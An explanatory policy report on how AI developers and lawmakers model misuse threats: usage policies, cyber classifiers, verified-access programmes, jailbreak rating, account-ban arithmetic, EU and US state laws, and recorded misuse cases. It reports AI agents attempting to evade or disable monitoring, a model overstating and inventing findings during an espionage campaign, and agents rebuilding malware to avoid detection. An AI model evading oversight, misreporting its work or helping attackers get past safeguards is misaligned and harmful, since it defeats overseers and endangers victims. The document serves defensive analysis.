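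The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. It forbids users from looking for or exploiting vulnerabilities in a system without its owner's authorisation. They may do the same work on their own systems, with the owner's permission, or in a bug bounty programme, where a company invites outsiders to report flaws. The rule depends on consent because authorised and unauthorised work can use the same techniques.

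Consent can't make a biological weapon acceptable, and the policy bans everyone from designing, producing or acquiring one. It also bans work to make a biological or chemical agent deadlier, more transmissible or more resistant to medical treatment. The invoice fraud comes under a separate ban on scams and phishing.

Examining a harm more closely can also lead a company to loosen a rule. In 2025, Anthropic narrowed its restrictions on political content to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters and campaigns, according to BrainAI Pro's *Anthropic tightens Claude usage policy, bans CBRN and high‑yield explosive assistance* (2025).

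Some of the policy's rules address harms that need no attacker. If a customer uses Claude to recommend how much home care somebody should receive, as the Arkansas algorithm did, a qualified person must review the recommendation and have the authority to change it. The person affected must also know that AI was involved. Where the law allows, a customer can grant a benefit in full without this review, presumably because a mistaken approval does the applicant no harm, but a reduced award still needs it. The rule requires "meaningful" review, but the staff who checked the English test results would probably have said theirs was meaningful, and Anthropic would find it hard to tell if they were wrong.

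### Four classes of cyber request

A rule about consent is hard to enforce because nothing in a request proves that the system's owner agreed, so Anthropic also uses classifiers to screen requests. In July 2026, it explained how the classifiers for its Claude Fable 5 model sort cyber requests.

| Class | Examples | Reasoning | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading antivirus software | Attackers gain far more than defenders, or the potential harm is very high | Block |
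| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (trial attacks on a client's systems), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Security professionals do this work every day, but so do attackers | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Mostly helps defenders | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
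| Benign | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Little or no chance of abuse | Allow |

The first row of the table would apply to the ransomware gang that attacked the hospital. No row applies to the invoice fraudsters, because Anthropic leaves scams without malware to other safeguards.

The boundary between the two middle classes depends on what other models can do. If many other models can find a flaw, Anthropic wants defenders to be able to find and fix it with Fable 5 too. If only Fable 5 can find it, the model would give attackers a new ability. The boundary therefore moves whenever another developer releases a better model.

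### Access for verified professionals

Security professionals whose work the classifiers block can apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Since October 2026 it has had three tiers: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Applicants describe their work, verify their identity and attest to their security controls. Individuals can get only Defense Access. The US government takes part in reviewing organisations that apply for Specialized Access.

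Anthropic also models how a legitimate applicant could become a threat, considering whether someone could divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to hand over its access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Anthropic can tailor the usage rules by contract for its own government customers. In 2025, it gave foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what it might allow, while keeping its bans on weapons design, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations.

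Verified users can do more than other users, but Anthropic watches them more closely. They still have to follow the usage policy, and most must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Their accounts are also worth stealing, so members with Defense Access have until 15 December 2026 to stop using API keys, which work like passwords for software, and to adopt a form of login that resists phishing.

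OpenAI also restricts which users can access GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions. In its September 2026 launch announcement, the company said that the public version refuses advanced cyber requests and that it would widen access through a programme called Daybreak. Axios reported the same month that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) shows how much depends on safeguards. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both models solved AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help and by routes that AISI had not deliberately planned. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI notes that the results don't reflect what the models do in public use with safeguards on. For an ordinary user who wants to attack a network like this one, the main obstacle is now getting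 past those safeguards.

### A novice who needs thirty answers and a team that needs one

Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025. They make its models harder to manipulate and block attempts to use them to design or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to TechEdt's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns*. Protections at this level must withstand individuals and small teams. Whether they would also withstand a larger, richer group depends on how much help each attacker needs.

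Suppose a novice needs 30 dangerous answers over several months, while a well-funded team of scientists needs only one, about a step that few specialists know. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of independent safety tests, gives GPT-6.2 Astra a 1.4 per cent chance of failing in a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons. Suppose also that attempts are independent, and that the developer closes the account after one unsuccessful attempt in five. The chance of getting an answer before losing the account is then

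$$\frac{0.014}{0.014 + 0.986 \times 0.2} \approx 0.07$$

With 20 accounts, the team has about a 75 per cent chance of getting its answer. The novice would lose an average of about 420 accounts before collecting all 30. At the 5.7 per cent failure rate that Gray Swan gives for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the novice would lose about 100.

Monitoring and account bans work better against a novice who needs to ask many questions than against someone who needs to ask very few, partly because a user's purpose is easier to recognize from thirty questions than from one. Anthropic's usage policy supports the bans by forbidding users to spread malicious activity across several accounts or to return after a ban.

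A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. If one jailbreak works on every question, a novice has to get past the safeguards only once, so a developer worried about novices should prioritize jailbreaks that work widely. In July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* compared four developers' safeguards and reported finding no such universal jailbreak against the two strongest.

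The team is harder to stop with monitoring, because its one question may look like ordinary research. A developer can block a wider range of questions on the few topics that matter most and ask anyone who needs those answers to prove who they are. But a team with millions of dollars could set up a plausible company to pass the identity check, or steal the model. Against such a team, account bans matter less than vetting users carefully and securing the model's parameters.

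### How the form of release changes the threat

In August 2026, GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* sorted current practice into five kinds of safeguard. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data and train the model afterwards to behave safely. Once the model is in use, they can monitor it and control who has access. They can also evaluate the model before release, which helps them decide whether to release it and how to design the other safeguards.

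How many of these remain useful depends on how the developer releases the model.

| Form of release | Who might misuse it | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer product | Anyone with an account | Block requests, monitor conversations, ban accounts |
| API, through which other companies build on the model | Those companies and their customers | The same, but with less knowledge of who is asking |
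| Trusted access | A dishonest member, or somebody using a member's account | Check identities, require better security, monitor use, withdraw access |
| Internal use | Employees, intruders, or the AI system itself | Restrict staff access, secure the parameters, monitor AI agents |
| Open weights | Anyone who can run a copy or get somebody else to | Very little after release; filtering and evaluation have to come first |

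The difference between an API and trusted access explains a restriction in Anthropic's programme. A verified security firm can use the model on its own code, but needs separate approval to use it for clients. Anthropic accepts applications for services in which the firm's own staff run the model and the client receives only a finished report or repaired code. It doesn't yet accept applications for products that customers use themselves, where someone Anthropic hasn't checked could be directing the model.

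Access can also depend on the cloud provider's software. The programme requires human review of automated safety flags by default, but Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, doesn't yet support this review. Anthropic therefore offers the programme on Bedrock only to organisations that already have an exemption from its data retention rules.

Ordinary usage rules cover only part of the threat inside an AI company. Business Standard reports, for example, that OpenAI has tested its monitoring against recorded and simulated incidents in which AI agents tried to evade or disable the monitoring.

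A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer monitor its use or control who has access to it. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan found open-weight models generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. That comparison probably understates the gap, because an attacker with a copy can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. Filtering the training data may hold up better, since the attacker would have to supply the missing knowledge. But the well-funded team in the example already has most of that knowledge and might be able to add it.

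### Rating a bypass by what the attacker gains

Developers constantly find new jailbreaks and need to decide which to fix first. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed the Jailbreak Rating Framework, a common scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Each jailbreak gets four scores from 0 to 3. The Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

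| Score | What 0 means | What 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond existing models and tools | The model performs much as it would without safeguards |
| Capability scope | It works for one action or target | It works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to steer it | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
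| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes great expense, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. Together they produce a rating from low to critical, but the capability gain limits how much the other scores can change it. Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to help flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Criminals already sell this service, so the jailbreak adds little marginal risk and gets a low rating even if anyone can find and use it. The Forum stresses that a score of zero doesn't make a jailbreak harmless, and leaves such cases to a platform's ordinary policies and standard security ratings.

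Anthropic had published a similar draft in July. It illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time would have given attackers something new, but today it would add no capability, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Anthropic's scale also separates skill at hacking from skill with language models, much as Zhang's taxonomy does. A jailbreak may help only expert hackers but be easy for them to use, or it may help complete beginners but need an AI specialist to set it up.

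A relative scale makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but because its baseline moves, it can hide growth in the total danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question, and the new framework doesn't settle it.

### Why refusal rates mislead

The simplest test of a safeguard is to send a model a list of harmful requests and count how many it refuses. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Anthropic criticised this method in a paper published on 13 November 2026. According to Business Standard, Anthropic objected that a model which refuses every question about suicide would score well, though a person in distress may need an empathetic reply and directions to human support.

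The paper's other main criticism is of single-prompt tests. A model may refuse a request at first but provide the same information several questions later. In one of the paper's examples, questions that look harmless individually add up to a romance scam aimed at vulnerable people. Even if each reply has only an independent 2 per cent chance of being unsafe, a conversation of 20 replies has a 33 per cent chance of containing at least one unsafe reply.

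Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user in a conversation, then failing the tested model if any of its replies is inappropriate. It also wants developers to measure unnecessary refusals. Conversations are harder to grade than single replies, and the AI systems that often do the grading have weaknesses. For example, they may pass a reply that contains harmful information because it also contains a warning.

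Longer tests suit the case of the novice in the earlier example, who needs sustained help. For the team that needs one answer, a single-prompt test can still be informative if specialists choose the question and the tester tries it many times.

### What wrong refusals cost

Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless cyber requests as a "safety margin," which it widened for Fable 5. Whether a wider margin justifies blocking more harmless requests depends on the harm model.

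Suppose one cyber request in 10,000 is dangerous, so a million requests include 100 dangerous ones. With a narrow margin, a classifier blocks 90 of the dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones (1 per cent). With a wide margin, it blocks 99 of the dangerous requests and about 50,000 harmless ones (5 per cent). The wider margin therefore stops nine more dangerous requests and causes about 40,000 more wrong refusals. If each wrong refusal wastes $10 of somebody's time, each additional dangerous request stopped costs about $44,000.

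This would not be worthwhile for invoice fraud, where better messages raised the group's chance of success from 0.02 to 0.036 and added only $800 to the expected loss per attempt, but it would be for a pathogen that could kill a million people. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, then preventing even a one in a million chance that a request leads to the outbreak is also worth $10 million.

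Cyber requests are harder to judge because a wrong refusal can leave a system vulnerable. If a hospital's engineer can't get help finding a flaw, a ransomware gang using a different model may exploit it. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum tells developers to weigh the benefits to defenders.

Anthropic's classifiers can also block work that the company considers safe. Anthropic lists taking malware apart to see how it works as a benign use, which the classifiers are not supposed to block. But on its verification programme page, it warns that they may interrupt malware analysis and suggests that professionals whose work they block apply for access.

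Verification reduces this burden for people who can get it. Anthropic says independent researchers and maintainers of open-source software (code that anyone can use and modify) are eligible for Defense Access if they have a paid plan. They can't get Red Team Access on their own, even if they do the same work as an eligible security firm. Anthropic could reduce this disadvantage by letting established researchers qualify through their record of responsibly reported flaws, though it would then have to check that the record belonged to the applicant.

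## Threat models in laws and public standards

The European Union and three American states have passed laws that limit a company's freedom to rewrite its own safety rules and the threat model behind them. The EU's rules set out how a company should analyse a risk, while the state laws define how much harm counts as a catastrophe and leave most of the analysis to the company.

### How the EU's code works

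The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives providers one way to meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act.

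Suppose a signatory wants to know whether its new model would help an unskilled gang attack hospitals across a country with ransomware. It would go through six steps:

1. Identify the risks. Every signatory must assess four: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights.
2. Write scenarios. The gang's attack would be one of them. The code requires an "appropriate" number of scenarios in "appropriate" detail.
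3. Model the risk. The provider describes the pathway from the model to the harm, using methods that are at least state of the art.
4. Estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. The provider can use percentages and euros, or words such as "unlikely" and "high".
5. Set acceptance criteria. For the four named risks, these include measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached. A tier might begin when the model takes over a simulated hospital network in 30 per cent of attempts. The provider must also leave a safety margin, so it might act at 20 per cent in case its testers missed something.
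6. Decide. The provider may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards or restrict the model, then repeat the analysis.

The scenario also affects how thoroughly the provider must test, because its evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario. This rule keeps providers from testing for misuse by skilled criminals with only a few plain prompts, but it also lets them make their tests less demanding by assuming weaker attackers.

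The code limits that choice for theft of the model's parameters. The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the code's safety rules, describes an outside attacker comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major hacking infrastructure. This attacker matches RAND's OC3 tier almost exactly. Every signatory must plan for this attacker and for insiders, unless its model is less capable than one anybody can already download.

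Before release, the provider sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report contains the results of the risk modelling, the reasons for accepting the risk, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The provider also sends the AI Office its unredacted safety framework. The provider publishes only summaries, and only where they are necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

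Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can enforce the duties on these providers from 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission enforces the Act, not the code, and following the code does not conclusively prove compliance. The Commission would probably find it easier to act against a provider that had written no scenarios than against one that had written poor ones, because the meaning of "appropriate" is open to lengthy legal dispute.

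### A harm model fixed in law

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the first of the three state laws. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

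- give expert-level help in making or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The figures are a harm model that only legislators can change. The three routes add part of a threat model but omit the attacker's skill and resources. The definition sets a number for severity but not for likelihood, so two developers could disagree about whether a one in 10,000 chance of an outbreak is "material".

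The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025). The state later replaced that definition. The new one, quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, uses California's figures of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion. New York doesn't count a fall in a company's share price as property damage, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*.

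Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. Its definitions and thresholds closely follow those in the other two states' laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### What falls outside the definition

The table applies California's definition to invented cases. The answers follow the law's plain wording, which a court might read differently.

| Case | Catastrophic? | Reason |
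|---|---|---|
| A small group makes a pathogen with expert-level help from a model, and thousands die | Yes | Weapons are one of the three routes |
| A gang uses a model to write ransomware and directs the attack itself, and 60 patients die | Probably not | A cyberattack counts only if the AI acts without meaningful oversight |
| An AI agent carries out the same attack unsupervised | Yes | It acts alone, and more than 50 people die |
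| Criminals commit 100,000 invoice frauds of $50,000 each | No | They steal $5 billion, but not in a single incident |
| An AI agent running a power grid causes a blackout by mistake, and 60 people die | Probably not | The agent committed no attack or crime and evaded nobody's control |
| An AI propaganda campaign swings an election | No | It causes no deaths, injuries or property damage |

The gang that directs its own attack is the most surprising omission, because companies' cyber frameworks usually focus on criminals who use AI as a tool. The EU's code covers cyber offence more broadly, including models that make large-scale attacks much easier for malicious actors. It also covers harmful manipulation, so a provider would have to consider the propaganda campaign.

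California also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model such as a chatbot). Under this legal baseline, a developer can excuse its model by pointing to a textbook, but not to a rival's chatbot. The exclusion covers only information, and helping a novice work out why an experiment failed may go well beyond anything in the textbook. It is less clear whether an ordinary website counts as another source if somebody posts a chatbot's dangerous answer there.

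From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers. This requirement does not include the definition of catastrophic risk, so that definition will be slow to change.

### NIST's threat profiles

The US government's most detailed public method is a voluntary guideline, NIST AI 800-1. It covers the deliberate misuse of "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that are good at tasks which could seriously endanger public safety. NIST published a second draft for comment in January 2025. President Trump revoked the executive order that prompted it the same month, and the institute at NIST that wrote it has since changed its name and mission. Regulators and companies can still use the draft's method.

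A developer starts before training by predicting what its model will be able to do, based on similar models already in use. It then writes "threat profiles" with four parts. For the hospital attack, a profile might look like this:

- Actor: a criminal gang with little technical skill.
- Chain of tasks: choose a hospital, get into its network, spread the ransomware, collect the ransom.
- Relevance of the model to each task: high for writing the ransomware, low for collecting the money.
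- Harm: cancelled operations, deaths and lost income.

A single capability may need several profiles, since a criminal group and a state would use a newly found software flaw differently.

For each profile, the developer estimates the likelihood and impact of the harm, in numbers if possible. NIST recommends considering how many malicious actors there are, what motivates them and what barriers they already face. The developer should also compare past predictions with what happened after similar models came out, which would show whether its estimates tend to be too high or too low.

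NIST's baseline includes other AI models that attackers can already use. Suppose a new chatbot explains a weapon-making step that no textbook covers but a rival chatbot already explains. The new chatbot adds little risk under NIST's method, but California's definition excludes the rival chatbot from the comparison.

The draft also recommends that testers compensate for their disadvantages compared with real attackers. For instance, if a red team has only two weeks and a criminal would have six months, the developer could give the team extra access to the model or split the task into easier pieces.

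### Whether the scope is too narrow

In 2024 comments on NIST's first draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and Data & Society, two American non-profits, objected that it excluded bias, discrimination and hallucination (a model's confident false statements). They argued that people can misuse a model to discriminate, and cited researchers who bypassed models' safeguards and got the models to answer a request for a video game that rewards violence against minorities.

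They also argued that developers can't separate the harms NIST included from the ones it left out. Fake sexual images mostly target women and LGBTQ people, and phishing affects age groups differently. A filter for fake sexual images might also remove harmless pictures of LGBTQ people, as some automated filters already do. They therefore wanted developers to consult social scientists, public health experts and the groups most likely to be targeted.

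NIST kept its focus on misuse in the second draft and referred developers to its other guidance for other risks. One practical reason for this focus is that a threat profile needs an actor with a goal, and a model's accidental error involves no such actor. Legislators also have reasons to keep the most burdensome duties narrow. California wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and the experts who led the EU's drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the safety chapter.

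These reasons don't justify leaving out deliberate discrimination, which has an actor, a route and victims, and fits NIST's four-part profile as easily as ransomware does. Hallucination, by contrast, mostly happens without an attacker, so it belongs in other guidance, but analysts of misuse still need to consider it. A novice may fail because an AI model gave a false laboratory instruction, and a risk model that leaves this out will overestimate the uplift. CDT and Data & Society's strongest argument is for wider expertise, since a developer can consult more people without adding any harms to the list.

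### Writing one's own model or using a prescribed one

California requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer sets its thresholds, but a threat model is not one of them, so a company could comply without describing an attacker. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York requires an identical framework.

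The advantage of this approach is that companies know their models best and can revise a threat model within weeks. Regulators can also learn from companies' different ideas about what might go wrong. California requires a company that makes a material change to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. That rule would have been useful when Google DeepMind removed figures from its thresholds without a clear explanation.

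The company chooses the attacker it will be judged against. It also breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, so it has a reason to write the framework vaguely. A promise of "appropriate" testing is harder to break, and harder to check, than a promise to test with a $1 million budget. The regulator also can't readily compare two companies if one assumes 20 capable gangs and the other assumes 2,000.

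Some legislators want the regulator to decide more of what developers' frameworks contain. In May 2026, Senator Gounardes introduced a bill in the New York State Senate that would have a state office set minimum standards for these frameworks by July 2028. A prescribed threat model would make results comparable and stop companies from choosing an attacker that suits them. A prescribed list of risks can also keep a company considering a particular risk, as it has with manipulation at OpenAI.

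A regulator that prescribes a threat model takes responsibility for getting it right. If it had told companies in 2025 to test novices with chatbots, RAND's results with an agent would have made the test outdated by April 2026. Companies might also stop looking for routes that weren't in the official threat model. The regulator also couldn't safely publish a detailed threat model for biological weapons.

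The EU's rule on theft suggests a better arrangement, in which a regulator would prescribe a few reference attackers as a minimum, update them every year, and require each company to add its own scenarios. Companies would publish the broad outline and send the dangerous details to the regulator in confidence. California doesn't routinely receive those details. Developers there may redact their published documents for reasons such as public safety, and need only explain the redactions and keep the full versions for five years.

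### Who checks the models

| | EU code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the threat model | The provider, for four named risks and any others it finds | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Outside checks the rules require | Independent evaluators test the model, with exceptions | None | None | A yearly audit from 2028 |
| Public body involved | AI Office | Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General |

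California lets companies decide how they use outside assessors. An earlier draft of its law would have required yearly audits, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. New York also dropped an audit requirement before finishing its law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. New York, by contrast, has created an enforcement office funded by fees on developers.

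Illinois goes further by requiring developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Akerman, another law firm, says the auditor's job is to check whether developers follow their own stated protocols. A company could therefore pass the audit by following a framework that tests the wrong stage of the pathway.

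The EU's independent evaluators examine the model itself. They must have expertise in the risk and no financial dependence on the provider, and the code suggests giving them at least 20 working days for most evaluations. That is enough time for many automated tests but half the length of the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. A provider that searches early and still finds no qualified evaluator can go ahead without one but must allow for the extra uncertainty.

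Illinois auditors and evaluators who run tests don't necessarily check whether a company chose the right attacker to model. The AI Office is better placed to check, because it receives the risk modelling from every signatory and can compare the assumptions. But it needs specialists who can recognise a bad assumption. The experts who led the code's drafting recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and pointed to the UK's AISI, which has hired technical experts from leading AI companies. AISI has the staff to test advanced models but no regulation to enforce.

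Incident reports also let regulators check a threat model against what attackers do. EU signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including theft of its parameters, within five days. California requires a report of a critical safety incident within 15 days, but parameter theft counts as one only if it results in death or injury. State officials might therefore not learn that a dangerous model was stolen until someone had used it to hurt people.

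## What recorded misuse and AI incidents show about the models

Reports of real misuse can correct a threat model only if readers know what each kind of evidence can establish. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sorts evidence about malicious use into three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use.

### Plausibility, performance and observed use

At the plausibility stage, testers ask whether a system can do a harmful task even once. In 2023, for example, MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. The exercise attracted policymakers' attention, but it didn't compare the chatbot with a search engine, so it couldn't measure how much risk the chatbot added. Failed attempts are also hard to interpret, since a better prompt might have worked.

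At the performance stage, researchers measure how well, how reliably and how cheaply an AI system does the task compared with other tools. In a field experiment, Kreps and Kriner sent human-written and AI-written letters to 7,132 American state legislators, who answered the AI letters only a few per cent less often. Somebody could therefore use AI to fake public opinion, but the experiment doesn't show that anybody is doing so.

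Goldstein and Sastry recommend recording how people use a system in practice, including what they use it for, who they are and how often they use it. Testers might worry that terrorists will ask a model for a new chemical weapon, then find that terrorists are using it to plan logistics, or that a state is asking about the chemicals. US government analysts made a similar mistake in the 1980s, when they feared that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide.

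Only the third stage involves real attackers. It is limited because many cases go undetected and because attackers who ignored one model may adopt the next. Goldstein and Sastry also focus on people who misuse AI and mostly leave out AI agents that act on their own.

### What developers have caught

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude to target about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check its results.

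Other developers' reports from that autumn described a more gradual change. OpenAI said in October 2025 that the attackers it caught were mostly adding AI to old methods to work faster, and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. In November, Google described malware, some of it still experimental, that queries a language model while running.

By September 2026, Anthropic thought that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (copying a model's abilities into another model without permission). The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that the cases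 had links to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen.

One of the groups, GTG-20006, appears to be a Russian espionage operation. It targeted more than 20 organisations, including government ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and rebuilt any that was detected. The human operator intervened mainly to adjust the workflow.

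Another set of cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money to keep it private. One of them broke into a software company and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

Anthropic has also studied a larger group of less prominent cases, the 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) notes that 67.3 per cent of these accounts used AI for offensive tools such as malware. Anthropic concluded that technical skill no longer separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones, and that the difference now lies in orchestration, meaning how well someone gets AI to carry out and connect the parts of an operation.

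### How the cases compare with the threat models

| | What company threat models mostly assume | What the published cases show |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Novices or experts, distinguished by skill and resources | States, criminals, spyware vendors, propaganda bodies and lone activists, some running campaigns far beyond their own skills |
| Route in cyberattacks | Help that removes a particular obstacle, such as finding a software flaw | Help at every stage, from choosing victims to sorting stolen data |
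| Route in biology | A novice making a known weapon, or an expert team making a new one | A request for help with a research grant application |
| Harm | Mass casualties or enormous financial loss | Espionage, stolen data, extortion, surveillance and fraud |

The first row complicates the use of thresholds that refer to a "low-skilled actor". In one of Anthropic's cases, an activist used stolen access to AI models to attack multiple victims, which the company says would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. Actor profiles need to list skill with AI separately, as Zhang's taxonomy does.

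The second row is closer to what analysts expected. Rodriguez and colleagues predicted that attack stages requiring fewer resources would allow more attacks, and the ShinyHunters affiliates fit that prediction. GTG-20006 is harder to model because its agents changed the malware in response to the victims' defences. A model with a fixed attack and defence would underestimate the risk from the group.

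In the biological case, Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant proposal on the chikungunya virus. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), the proposed research concerned the virus's ability to spread and evade immunity. Anthropic said such work could lead to better vaccines but also to a more dangerous virus. Someone writing such a proposal probably has scientific training, but Anthropic had designed the safeguards on its 2025 models mainly to stop novices from recreating known weapons. It said those models were too weak to help a sophisticated user much, but that it could not say the same of its current models.

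One blocked request is weak evidence about the threat, because it doesn't establish that the applicant meant harm or that Claude's help would have made the research more likely to succeed. But it gives evaluators a reason to test models' help with planning research as well as with known weapons.

Almost none of the harm in published cases would meet the severity tests in company frameworks. This is consistent with the frameworks guarding against the wrong things, with their safeguards working, and with catastrophes being rare.

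### What the record leaves out

Developers can publish only the misuse they detect, and they choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found, so nobody can use them to calculate, for example, what share of attackers work for states.

Skilled attackers are also harder to catch. Suppose 1,000 careless amateurs and 50 professional groups misuse a model, and the developer detects half of the amateurs but only 4 per cent of the professionals. It would find 500 amateurs and two professional groups, a ratio of 250 to one, when the true ratio is 20 to one. A larger sample collected in the same way would have the same bias. If the developer then improved its monitoring of professionals, its next report could show a rise in sophisticated attacks even if the number of attackers had not changed.

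Monitoring can also fail without the developer noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's document, says that Anthropic disclosed a classifier gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. A lack of recorded cases during such a gap would be poor evidence that nobody was misusing the model. Developers of open-weight models have even less evidence about whether their models are being misused.

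Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, and said the models' safeguards greatly reduce their ability to carry it out. Attackers may also have preferred older models with weaker safeguards, or used the newer ones without being caught. Deciding between these explanations would require an independent test of how much misuse Anthropic's monitoring catches. Goldstein and Sastry noted in 2024 that no third party verified how much misuse any company's monitoring catches.

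The published cases can't directly measure uplift either, although Anthropic tries to judge how much AI improved an attacker's speed, scale and depth.

Even a complete record of incidents would cover only the past. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". It proposes that analysts systematically invent and refine catastrophic scenarios so that they have something to assign probabilities to. These scenarios also need to be checked, because a detailed story can seem more likely than it is.

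### Predicting the first major AI-enabled attack

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a Belfer Center paper that Stephen Casper and colleagues published in October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and ask what led to it. The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions.

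Casper explained the reasoning in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). A major event is a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. California's law uses the same figures.

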